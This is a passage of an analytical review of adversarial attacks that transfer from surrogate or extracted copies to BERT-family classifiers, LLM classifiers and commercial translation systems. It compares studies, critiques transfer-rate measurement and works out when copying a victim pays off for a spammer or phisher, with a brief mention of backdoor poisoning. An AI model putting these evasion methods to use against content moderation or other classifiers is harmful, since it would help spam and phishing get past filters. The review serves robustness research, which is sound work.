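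The team concludes that its attack is more than twice as effective as the black-box attacks in the best case. Against the strongest rival on each task, it is 1.2 to 1.9 times as effective at 1x. The rivals' success rates change with the number of queries used to build the copy, so the rivals evidently searched the copy too, using only its outputs. The table therefore compares ways of using a copy, and it doesn't show whether having a copy beats searching the victim directly. Run directly on a BERT trained on AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 87% of texts, far more than any of the transferred attacks in the table.

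The comparison also mixes typos with synonyms. A misspelled word that BERT breaks into meaningless pieces may well hurt the victim more than a mild synonym, regardless of how the attack chose which word to change. Only DeepWordBug makes the same kind of change as the gradient method, whose advantage over it ranges from 1.2 times on blog posts to 2.6 times on Trustpilot. Even that comparison may not be fair, since He and colleagues don't give the number of typos per text for either attack. They also didn't ask people whether the altered texts were still readable.

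### What the transfer rates count

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a transfer rate that counts only the examples that fooled the surrogate. He and colleagues describe theirs more loosely, as the victim's misclassification rate on adversarial samples, so they may have included texts that the victim misclassified even before they were altered.

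That could matter on Trustpilot, where the victim misclassifies 14.5% of ordinary reviews. If the team counted every test review, and the victim's original mistakes all remained mistakes, the attack overturned 40% of the victim's correct answers instead of 48.6%. On AG News, the same correction lowers the figure from 47.5% to about 44%.

A low transfer rate isn't evidence that a classifier is robust if the classifier already misclassified most of the original texts. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports how adversarial examples made on BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers affected Llama Guard 2, Meta's language model for screening content. The transfer rate was the share of these examples that Llama Guard classified correctly before the change and misclassified after it. On Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, the rate was only 1.8% to 3.1%. But Llama Guard recognised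 only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in Jigsaw, because its list of harms doesn't cover mere rudeness, so few examples could count as transfers.

He's experiment also does not show how much the copying contributed. The copy and the victim both start from the same public BERT, and they may share weaknesses for that reason alone. Isolating the effect of the victim's answers would require a second surrogate, a BERT fine-tuned on public news stories with public labels instead of the victim's answers, which He and colleagues did not include. The higher rates at 5x suggest that the answers help, but most of the transfer at 1x could in principle come from the shared starting point.

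### When the copy and the victim are different models

All the results so far assume that the attacker guessed the victim's encoder correctly. He and colleagues dropped that assumption on AG News, using the gradient method and 1x queries. They first paired the two sizes of BERT in every combination.

| Victim | Surrogate | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate | Loss compared with a matching surrogate |
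|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% | – |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% | 28% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% | – |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% | 22% |

The last two rows matter most for an attacker choosing a surrogate. Against a BERT-base victim, BERT-large makes a copy that is 0.2 points more accurate (about three of the 1,457 test stories), but its adversarial examples transfer at a rate 10.3 points lower. Krishna and colleagues had advised attackers to fine-tune the strongest model available and treat a matching architecture as secondary. That advice holds for building a working classifier, but on this evidence it is wrong for finding the victim's mistakes.

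He and colleagues read the first row as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. A rough check fits their reading: averaged over both surrogates, the adversarial examples fooled the BERT-large victim 51.0% of the time and the BERT-base victim 42.4%. But matching the surrogate's size to the victim's had a larger effect. The two matched pairs average 53.4% and the two mismatched pairs 40.0%, so a mismatch in size alone lowers the attacker's success rate by about 13 points, or a quarter. Capability also can't be the whole explanation, because examples from the BERT-base surrogate fooled the BERT-large victim less often than the BERT-base victim.

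The team then kept BERT-base as the surrogate and changed the victim's model family. RoBERTa has much the same structure as BERT but was trained differently, while XLNet was trained to predict words in varying orders. Both split text into pieces differently from BERT.

| Victim | Accuracy of the BERT-base copy | Transfer rate | Loss compared with the BERT-base victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.48% | 47.5% | – |
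| BERT-large | 89.88% | 42.7% | 10% |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.45% | 36.4% | 23% |
| XLNet-base | 89.27% | 34.4% | 28% |
| XLNet-large | 89.66% | 32.7% | 31% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.74% | 27.7% | 42% |

The copies' accuracies are within 1.2 points of one another, but their transfer rates differ by almost 20 points. An attacker can therefore tell very little from a copy's accuracy about whether its adversarial examples will fail. Of the four victims from other families, RoBERTa-large had the most accurate copy and was also the hardest to fool.

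He et al. conclude that the attacks remain effective despite some drops. At a 27.7% success rate, an attacker would get about 28 of 100 texts past the classifier. That would be plenty for a spammer, but probably not enough for someone who needs one particular text to get through.

The ordering within the table is not fully reliable. If the team attacked all 1,457 test stories, the choice of stories alone makes each rate uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. That is too small to explain the gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, but it could explain the two-point gap between RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base. The tables don't report variation across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another random seed. All the results also come from a single dataset of short news texts with four topics.

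### A mismatched victim or a sturdier one

The second table has a more serious weakness because it has only one surrogate. For the two sizes of BERT, we can compare each victim's matched and mismatched attackers, but RoBERTa and XLNet have no matched attacker. RoBERTa-base may have resisted because the examples came from a mismatched model, or because it resists typos better than BERT whatever their source.

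The transfer rate from a RoBERTa copy to a RoBERTa victim is missing. If it were 36.4%, the attacker with a BERT copy would have lost nothing by guessing the victim's architecture wrong. If it were 59.3%, as for the pair of BERT-large models, the wrong guess would have lost the attacker 39% of the successes. The losses in the last column of the second table therefore mix the effect of a mismatch with any difference in the victims' robustness. The baseline matters even for BERT-large, whose loss is 10% relative to the BERT-base pair and 28% relative to its own matched pair.

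In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks directly on public BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that can assign several emotions to one text. They measured the average share of the original labels that each attack removed. DeepWordBug's typos removed 34.1% of BERT's labels and 33.7% of RoBERTa's on one dataset, and 20.9% and 24.8% on another. RoBERTa was therefore no more resistant to typos, which suggests that the mismatch accounts for at least part of He's loss. This evidence is indirect and thin, because different people had trained these models, on a different task, and none of them was RoBERTa-large.

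A gradient-based attack in the same study removed 28.7% of BERT's labels but only 8.1% of RoBERTa's. The gap may only mean that RoBERTa's gradients are a poor guide to its weak points, not that RoBERTa is more robust. He's attack takes its gradients from the BERT copy, so uninformative RoBERTa gradients would not protect a RoBERTa victim.

In 2020, Sun and colleagues had found that an attack lost more of its effect between families. They chose typos to fool BERT, then gave the misspelled sentences to two recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. Five typos lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%. The network built on ordinary word vectors fell from 85.4% to 75.8%, and the one that also used character sequences fell from 85.7% to 76.4%. They did not choose typos against the recurrent networks themselves, so here too the smaller losses could come from the mismatch between models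 or from the recurrent networks being less sensitive to typos.

My reading of the evidence would be worthless without matched pairs for each model family. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied transfer between text classifiers in more detail in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*.

### Later attacks of the same kind

Nobody seems to have repeated He's pairings on either the original models or newer encoders. Chen and colleagues cite the transfer result but used their copies to infer facts about authors. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use different methods, which makes direct comparison difficult.

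Wang's team comes closest to the two-stage design, but with a far smaller first stage. The attacker sends the victim only 50 texts and sees only the labels it returns. A public model turns each text and its label into a vector, and a clustering program sorts these vectors into three groups. The attacker trains a 12-layer surrogate to predict a text's group. To alter a text, the attacker finds the group furthest from it in meaning and replaces words with synonyms that push the surrogate towards that group. The search stops when the surrogate changes its answer or the altered text differs too much from the original.

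The attacker then sends one altered text. On film-review sentences sorted into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive", the altered text changed the label 32.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.8% for GPT-4.1. With five different versions to try, the rates rose to 56.1% and 80.7%. Some of these changes are probably slight, since a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success.

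It is doubtful how much of this is due to copying. With fifty texts in batches of 32, the surrogate took two training steps per pass, or six over its three passes. When Wang and colleagues skipped the copying and used a ready-made model for a similar task as the surrogate, their two measures of success fell by an average of 26.15% and 22.95%. But the texts also stayed slightly closer to the originals. A barely trained surrogate may simply be slow to change its answer, which would lead the program to replace more words before stopping.

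*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains four surrogates on the task instead of copying the victim, and none of them shares the victim's architecture. It combines the four under several different weightings. For each weighting, it replaces words with synonyms until the text has changed more than the attacker wants, then undoes the least useful replacements. From the results it selects ten versions, preferring those whose close variants also fool the surrogates, on the theory that such examples depend less on the quirks of any one model.

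On AG News, at least one of the ten versions fooled a BERT victim for 58.8% of texts. The best BERT-base copy in He's experiments reached 53.6%, but with a single attempt per text. Ten independent attempts would reach 58.8% with a success rate of only 8.5% each. The attempts are surely not independent, because a text that resists one version tends to resist the others. In Wang's results on GPT-4.1, for example, five independent attempts at 50.8% each would have succeeded 97% of the time, but the actual rate was 80.7%. The rate for one attempt must lie between 8.5% and 58.8%, which is too wide a range to tell whether four mismatched surrogates do better than one matched copy.

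On AG News, the same ten-version attack gave 38.7% against Llama 3 8B, 41.6% against Mistral 7B and 32.3% against GPT-3.5. The drop from BERT to GPT-3.5 is 45%, similar to He's largest loss, and has the same two possible explanations.

Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, go further and send no queries before the attack. Their surrogate is the language model GPT-2 with a single layer on top, trained on a different dataset for the same task. The program keeps the first half of a text and uses GPT-2 to write a new second half, steering it towards the wrong category with the surrogate's gradients. The success rate against BERT ranged from 0.7% and 5.1% on two spam datasets to 43.3% and 54.6% on two datasets of sensitive information.

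Success rates against other victims, including RoBERTa, XLNet and DeBERTa, were mostly close to or higher than those against BERT. Because GPT-2 differs in architecture from all of the victims, the test can't show whether a matching surrogate would have worked better. Rewriting half of a text is also a much heavier change than a few typos. In a small check, four people assigned the original label to the rewritten texts about as often as before (82% against 84% on one dataset), but rated how well the meaning survived at only 3.8 out of 5.

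### When a copy pays for itself

Whether a copy is worth its fixed cost depends on how many texts the attacker wants to alter. Let $C$ be the queries for the copy, $t$ its transfer rate, $q$ the queries per text of a direct search and $s$ that search's success rate. For $N$ texts, the copy costs $C + N$ queries, since each altered text goes to the victim once, and fools the victim $tN$ times. The direct search costs $q/s$ queries per success. The copy is cheaper per success when

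$$N > \frac{C}{q\,t/s - 1}.$$

The price per query cancels. For AG News, $C$ is 112,000 and $t$ is 0.475. TextFooler needed 357 queries per text on BERT and succeeded 87% of the time, so $q\,t/s$ is about 195 and the copy pays off after roughly 580 texts. The table applies the formula to other cases. The figures come from separate experiments on separately trained victims, so only their rough size is meaningful.

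| Victim's task | Copy | Direct search | Copy is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 112,000 queries, 47.5% transfer | TextFooler, 357 queries, 87% success | 580 texts |
| AG News | 560,000 queries, 53.6% transfer | TextFooler, 357 queries, 87% success | 2,560 texts |
| Yelp | 520,000 queries, 35.5% transfer | TextFooler, 827 queries, 93% success | 1,650 texts |
| AG News | 112,000 queries, 47.5% transfer | LBA, labels only, 100 queries, 78% success | 1,870 texts |
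| Film reviews, five categories | 50 queries, 50.6% transfer | DeepWordBug, 28 queries, 57% success | 3 texts |

The last row uses Wang's results for a DistilBERT victim and shows how much depends on the size of the first stage. He et al. did not measure transfer for copies made with fewer than 1x queries, although their AG News copy lost little accuracy with a tenth as many. If the transfer rate of that smaller copy were half as high, using it would still save queries overall after about 116 texts.

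Direct attacks that use fewer queries raise the threshold. The attack in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) uses 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks. If TextFooler's 357 queries fell by that much with no loss of success, an AG News copy would save queries only after about 2,350 texts. Compared with Liu's ten-query attack, the copy would save queries only after almost 16,000 texts, though Liu's attacker must have labelled data for the task.

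By these calculations, direct search is better for an attacker with one phishing email, and building a copy is better for an attacker running a spam campaign. The calculations leave out the risk of detection, which also favours the copy.

An attacker can also combine the two approaches by sending the transferred text first and searching directly only if it fails. On AG News this would take about 188 queries per text instead of 357, so the queries saved would exceed those used to build the copy after roughly 660 texts. The combined success rate could reach 93% if the texts that resist transfer were no harder to attack directly than the rest, but that assumption is optimistic.

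Other attacks use the surrogate for part of the search, which saves queries. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) uses a substitute model from a similar subject area to decide which words matter, so the attacker queries the victim only to try replacements. *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021) describes a version that trains the substitute on the victim's own probabilities, making the substitute a partial copy. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reports that, on image classifiers, substitute models could match the success of query-only attacks with up to a thousand times fewer queries, and that switching between methods worked best.

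## Controlled experiments: which differences between models reduce transfer

He and colleagues could not tell whether RoBERTa and XLNet resisted examples from a BERT copy because they differed from the copy or because they are harder to fool in general. Separating these explanations requires a pool of models in which every victim also has a matched surrogate. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues built such a pool in *Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability* (2020), published in revised form as *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2021).

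The pool has 63 classifiers. Sixty are small networks with one to six layers, either LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs or convolutional networks. Each kind comes in six versions that differ in their input. Four take whole words and differ only in the initial word vectors, which are either random or from one of three public collections (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). A fifth takes single characters. The sixth uses ELMo, an older pretrained model that computes a word's vector from its spelling and context. The other three classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The team trained all of them on AG News and again on MR, the film-review sentences.

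They attacked the models with two methods that replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a public dictionary of word relations. PWWS ranks words by how much the prediction depends on each one and how much its best synonym lowers the probability of the correct label, then replaces them in that order. The genetic attack combines altered texts from a population and changes them at random. For each pair of models, they took 500 altered texts that had fooled the surrogate and counted how many the victim misclassified.

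### Subtracting the base transfer rate

Two of the small models show why raw transfer rates are misleading. One is a convolutional network and the other a bidirectional LSTM, but both have one layer and use fastText vectors, so they differ only in architecture. Adversarial examples from the LSTM fooled the convolutional network 40% of the time, and those from the convolutional network fooled the LSTM 36% of the time. The mismatch in architecture seems to reduce transfer about equally in both directions.

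The base transfer rates, measured with examples from a second network of the same design but different random starting weights, were 69% for the convolutional network and 53% for the LSTM. The mismatch therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 29 percentage points against the convolutional network and 17 against the LSTM.

Yuan and colleagues subtracted each victim's base rate in this way before averaging over victims. The subtraction also removes most of the victim's ordinary mistakes, which occur regardless of the attacker's surrogate. Other researchers prefer a ratio. Gu and colleagues describe a 2021 measure that divides the damage from a transferred attack by the damage from a direct white-box attack on the same victim.

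### The loss from each difference

The table shows how many points the attacker lost when surrogate and victim differed in one respect only.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic attack | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (words, characters or pieces) | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Starting word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
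| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the genetic attack lost only a tenth to a quarter as much as PWWS. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its random changes keep it from exploiting quirks of one surrogate. They also warn that PWWS has higher base rates, so the genetic attack could lose less. An attacker cares about the rate that remains, which may be lower after a small loss from a low base than after a large loss from a high one.

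The figures for word vectors probably overstate how much a mismatch reduces transfer, because they seem to be averages of the differences regardless of sign, and a mismatch sometimes increased transfer. Examples from models with fastText vectors fooled models with random starting vectors 48.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for examples from other random-vector models.

Differences in capacity reduced transfer only slightly, while He and colleagues lost 10 to 17 points when they paired BERT-base with BERT-large. These results are compatible because adding a layer to an LSTM changes little besides capacity, whereas BERT-base and BERT-large also start from separately pretrained weights. An attacker who picks the wrong size therefore has the wrong encoder too.

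Tokenization has the largest effect on transfer. The next table shows the source of this effect in raw transfer rates, averaged over all models with the same kind of input.

| Surrogate's input | Victim: whole words, random vectors | Victim: characters | Victim: ELMo | Victim: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, random vectors | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Characters | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
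| ELMo | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT family | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

The transfer rate roughly halves when attacks move between word-based and character-based models. An example from Yuan's team suggests a reason. They replaced "Storage" in a news headline with eight substitutes and measured how far each lowered a model's confidence in the right topic. In each of the twelve word-based models, five of the substitutes, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", changed the confidence by exactly the same amount. That would happen if the models had no vectors for these five words and treated them all as the same unknown word. A character model can still use the letters, and BERT splits a rare word into familiar pieces. So PWWS may have been exploiting vocabulary gaps that character models and BERT do not have.

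This also limits how useful the 28.6-point figure is to an attacker today. No model in the pool combines BERT's architecture with whole-word or character input, so the figure comes mainly from comparing older networks with one another. It does not measure how much transfer an attacker loses when BERT and RoBERTa split the same word into different pieces.

### Why BERT is a better surrogate than victim

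Transfer between LSTMs and the BERT family depends on direction. Examples from LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while examples from the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Transfer within each family was higher, at 39.6% for the BERT family and 44.8% for LSTMs. Compared with examples from the target's own family, examples from the other family were 21 points less successful against BERT-family models and 9 points less successful against LSTMs. BERT's greater robustness therefore explains only part of the asymmetry.

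Yuan and colleagues explain this by the number of words a prediction depends on. For the headline about "Storage", most of the small models depended mainly on three words: "Storage", "servers" and "HP". The predictions of the BERT family depended on more of the sentence. Changing "Storage" to "depot" cut the log probability of the correct topic by more than 1 in six of the twelve word-based models, so the probability fell by more than 63%. In BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the log probability dropped by 0.02 at most. An attack on an LSTM can stop after changing a few words, which hardly affects BERT. An attack on BERT has to change more of the text, and probably changes the few words that the LSTM depends on along the way. This explanation of attacks on BERT is an inference from one headline, and the team did not test it directly.

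The paper's figures hardly support its conclusion that examples from the BERT family transfer slightly worse than others. Against LSTMs, examples from the BERT family transferred slightly more often than those from convolutional networks (35.7% compared with 34.3%). BERT is a good choice from this pool for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, because it was the only kind of surrogate with a decent transfer rate against every kind of victim.

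Results for individual pairings help answer the question that He and colleagues left open. Examples from eight of the word-based models fooled BERT between 10% and 13% of the time, RoBERTa between 15% and 20%, and ALBERT between 19% and 25%. All three victims are equally unlike these surrogates, and RoBERTa was easier to fool than BERT. If the same holds for typos, RoBERTa resisted examples from He's BERT copy because the architectures didn't match, and He's figures understate how much guessing the wrong architecture reduced transfer.

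### Several dissimilar surrogates

An attacker who cannot identify the victim can attack several surrogates at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of the surrogates in an ensemble and searched for changes that fool the average. To choose the members, they scored each candidate set $v$ by how well its best member does against each model $t$ in the pool $T$:

$$F(v) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in v} r(s,t)$$

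where $r(s,t)$ is the transfer rate from $s$ to $t$. A new member raises the score only if it beats the existing members against some victim, so the formula rewards differences.

The table of inputs above shows the effect if each of its four columns counts as one victim. A word-based surrogate with random vectors scores 28.8%. Adding a second word-based surrogate with GloVe vectors raises the score to 30.3%, while adding a surrogate from the BERT family instead raises it to 39.7%. A set with one surrogate of each of the four kinds scores 48.0%.

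Those scores only predict how an ensemble will do. In the actual attacks, ensembles clearly beat single surrogates, and some beat the average base transfer rate, which is what a perfectly matched single surrogate would achieve on average. Adding members beyond six brought negligible gains.

The team then condensed a six-member ensemble into a list of word replacements, such as "funny" to "laughable" in a positive review. The ensemble included a word-based LSTM, a character-based convolutional network, an ELMo model and BERT. An attacker applies the highest-ranked replacements to a text without querying any model. The team allowed the attacks to change up to 30% of the words, but they changed only 15.0% on AG News and 9.0% on MR.

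| Victims | AG News, rules from the ensemble | MR, rules from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 62.7% | 86.8% |
| Word-based | 69.9% | 90.1% |
| Character-based | 49.2% | 80.0% |
| ELMo | 57.5% | 89.3% |
| BERT family | 33.4% | 65.8% |

PWWS, which queries each victim directly, averaged 66.6% and 90.8%, and the rules came within four points of that without querying the victim. The rules' overall figures slightly overstate transfer because the six surrogates are among the 63 victims. On AG News, the rules succeeded on only a third of texts against the BERT family.

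Later results suggest that dissimilar surrogates are not enough without a good search. Liu and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ensemble attacks, giving each ten attempts per text. On AG News, running TextFooler on an ensemble fooled BERT 12.7% of the time, word replacement rules did so 22.4% of the time, and their own method did so 58.8% of the time. Their weighting of the surrogates contributed little, since random weights gave 57.3%. The gain apparently came mostly from searching repeatedly and undoing the least useful changes.

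### Shared training data and universal triggers

Yuan's team trained every surrogate on the victim's own training set with the true labels, which a real attacker usually lacks, and did not test model extraction. Training on the victim's answers instead could raise transfer, because the surrogate may learn the victim's mistakes, but querying with unsuitable texts could lower it. Neither effect can be measured with the pool.

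*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives some evidence on the role of training data. A universal trigger is a phrase that an attacker puts in front of any text to change the label a classifier gives it. Song, Yu and colleagues made triggers with a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a fluent phrase. They adjusted the numbers using the gradients of an LSTM sentiment classifier and banned words that express sentiment. The trigger "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" cut the LSTM's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%.

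The team then tested triggers on other models. In the table, SST is the collection of film-review sentences that SST-2 is drawn from, and the drops are in percentage points.

| Trigger made on | Victim | Drop on positive reviews | Drop on negative reviews | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on SST | BERT trained on SST | 13.9 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| BERT trained on SST | LSTM trained on SST | 41.3 | 25.3 | 33.3 |
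| LSTM trained on IMDB | LSTM trained on SST | 33.7 | 30.1 | 31.9 |
| LSTM trained on SST | LSTM trained on IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 | 23.5 |

Song and colleagues describe these figures as an accuracy drop "of 14% to 51%" for BERT, without saying whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. They almost certainly mean percentage points. The SST test set has 909 positive and 912 negative sentences, so the LSTM's drops of 41.26 and 25.33 points correspond to 375 and 231 sentences. If those figures were shares of its original accuracy, they would not give whole numbers of sentences. BERT's accuracy therefore fell from 92.9% to about 79% on positive reviews and from 91.2% to about 40% on negative ones.

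The second and third rows have the same victim. One surrogate had the victim's training data but a different architecture, and the other had its architecture but different training data. The average drops are within two points of each other, so for this attack, lacking the victim's training data reduced transfer about as much as lacking its architecture. IMDB and SST are both collections of film reviews, so transfer would probably fall further if the attacker's texts were on another subject.

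Triggers also show little of the asymmetry that Yuan and colleagues found, since the average drops from LSTM to BERT and from BERT to LSTM are almost equal. Unlike a synonym swap, a trigger adds new words and leaves the original ones in place, so the number of words a prediction depends on may matter less. A trigger needs no queries per text, but a provider can filter the phrase after noticing it. People also judged only 44% of these phrases natural, compared with 83% of real text.

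### Newer encoders and language models as victims

No published study seems to have repeated Yuan's design on DeBERTa or ModernBERT, and recent tests on encoders are smaller or have a different aim. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses surrogates to choose which training texts to poison, so that the victim later misclassifies texts that contain a hidden signal. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT worked well as surrogates for one another, while an LSTM surrogate did worse against all three, particularly on IMDB. That agrees with Yuan's rates from LSTM to BERT, though poisoning is a different attack. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, Chiramal and Soh (2025) altered a single sentence in twelve ways. Eleven versions fooled BERT, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT, but a test on one sentence is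 far too small to rank the models.

Besides AG News, Liu and colleagues tested their ensemble on Yelp reviews, against language models that classify text from instructions. At least one of ten versions of each text changed the label for 65.0% of texts with Llama 3 8B, 72.9% with Mistral 7B and 64.4% with GPT-3.5, compared with 93.0% for BERT. The surrogates were ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network, so attacks built on small, old classifiers still worked against much larger language models, though the three tested date from 2022 to 2024.

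*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on current products. It attacks decision models, which take instructions, a text and a list of options and return a choice or a score instead of written text. One such model can replace many separately trained classifiers. The team used the scores of a model called Jev to build about 10,000 altered texts, with typos, synonyms and reworded sentences, and then ran the same texts on five other decision models. They counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a text changed the decision. A second count included only the altered versions for which two outside language models both still gave the original correct answer.

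| Victim | Success, all edits | Success, checked edits only | Share that survives the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacked directly) | 69.7% | 36.6% | 53% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 41% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 26% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 28% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 58% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 38% |

Between 39% and 52% of texts seem to transfer without the check, and 13% to 23% with it. The check also rejects valid edits that happen to fool one of the two outside models, so the true rates probably lie between the rates with and without the check. Decision models can answer the same request differently when it is repeated, which adds some failures that no attacker caused.

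AutoTrust was trained to imitate Jev's decisions, so it is something like an extracted copy. It had the lowest checked rate of the five, although it should have been among the easiest to attack if copying passed on many of the original's weaknesses. AutoTrust is also a large model, built on a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and its size may have hidden an inherited weakness. The test measured transfer from the original to the copy, whereas an attacker needs transfer from the copy to the original. Still, the result is a reason for caution about how much of a victim's vulnerability an attacker can reproduce by copying its answers.

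In a final test, Lan and colleagues selected 141 edits that tended to fool several models and ran them on 30 models, including 24 that were not used in the selection. Every model made errors. The most resistant of the 24 failed on 11.4% of the edits. It is a small model, with about 340 million parameters, so size alone does not determine how well a model resists these edits.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

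Most explanations of transfer come from research on images. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ones and adds its own. In one of the existing explanations, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) propose that models learn patterns from the training data that predict the label well but break easily. Any model trained on the same data can learn the same pattern, and if the surrogate and the victim both do, a change that breaks it in the surrogate also breaks it in the victim.

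Yuan's team tested this directly by also making replacement rules without any model. They counted how often each word appears with each label in the training set. In the film reviews (MR), for example, "toilet" was associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones, so one rule replaces "toilet" with "bathroom". Rules from word counts alone succeeded 68.0% of the time on MR, compared with 86.8% for the rules from the ensemble. On AG News, the rates were 29.0% and 62.7%. Coincidental associations between words and labels thus explain much of the transfer between film-review classifiers, but less than half of it between news classifiers.

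The account also fits the greater resistance of pretrained models. BERT and ELMo learned about words from a large body of other text, so their predictions should depend less on chance patterns in one training set. The count-based rules fooled the BERT family only 35.9% of the time on MR and 17.9% on AG News. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu's three language models, which apparently classified the texts from instructions without training on the task, still changed their labels on 32% to 42% of the AG News stories.

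Some of the transfer may occur because the altered texts deserve their new label. Yuan's rules include replacing "average" with "mediocre" and "funny" with "laughable" in positive reviews, and a competent reader might change their verdict too. Such a text transfers to every good classifier. Lan's table supports this explanation, because invalid edits made up a larger share of the successes on four of the five other models than on Jev itself. Transfer rates measured without checking whether the edits preserve meaning, including Yuan's, are therefore probably too high.

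An older account attributes adversarial examples to networks responding almost linearly to their input, so that many tiny changes add up. This explanation fits images, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly, better than text, where an attacker replaces a few words outright. It also gives no obvious reason why tokenization would matter most.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that transfer comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than its vectors have dimensions. Networks usually do this, so the directions for different features cannot all be at right angles. If two feature directions are 60 degrees apart, raising one feature by 1 also raises the reading of the other by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to raise the score of the wrong class through unrelated features.

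In their simplest model, the best way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is to change each input feature $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. If a second network has the same arrangement but rotated, every such product is unchanged, so the same attack works on both. If the arrangement differs, the attack fails. The team tested this on small artificial networks and varied how strongly the input features occurred together. When they occurred independently, networks with different random seeds settled on different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred in fixed pairs the rate was 33%, and when a single pattern governed all of them it was 98%. Networks with enough dimensions for every class had no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

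They found the predicted patterns in image classifiers as well, but did not test text. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, based on toy models and an image network.

For text, the similarity account correctly predicts that attacks transfer well between models with the same architecture and training data. It also suggests why tokenization matters most, since changing one word alters a single input in a word-based model and several in a character-based one. But similarity is the same in both directions, so on its own it predicts equal losses from LSTM to BERT and from BERT to LSTM. In Yuan's figures, the losses are 21 and 9 points respectively. Some other property of the victim model, such as how many words its predictions depend on, must explain the difference.

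## Experiments on commercial services

Researchers trained or downloaded most of the victim models described so far, so they could choose the architecture and measure a base transfer rate. They can do neither with a commercial service. They don't know which model answers their queries, how the provider preprocesses the text, or whether the provider has recently replaced the model. Live tests therefore reveal less about causes than laboratory tests do, but only they can show whether laboratory rates hold for real products.

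In the fullest live test, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020, *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*) copied three commercial translation systems and used the copies to find inputs that the originals mistranslate.

### A rehearsal with known translators

The team first trained its own German-to-English translators on transcripts of TED talks, treated them as black boxes, and trained copies on their output. A translation service returns a sentence without probabilities, so the copy has to learn from the equivalent of hard labels. Some of the translators were Transformers, the attention-based design that BERT also uses, and others were convolutional networks. The attacker's queries were either the victim's own training sentences or three times as many sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

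The team scored the translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. To compare a copy with its victim, they used the victim's translation as the reference. The resulting similarity score is roughly equivalent to agreement between classifiers.

| Victim | Copy | Attacker's sentences | Victim's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Similarity |
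|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | The victim's own | 34.6 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Parliament | 34.6 | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | The victim's own | 34.6 | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Parliament | 34.6 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| Convolutional | Transformer | The victim's own | 34.3 | 34.2 | 69.7 |

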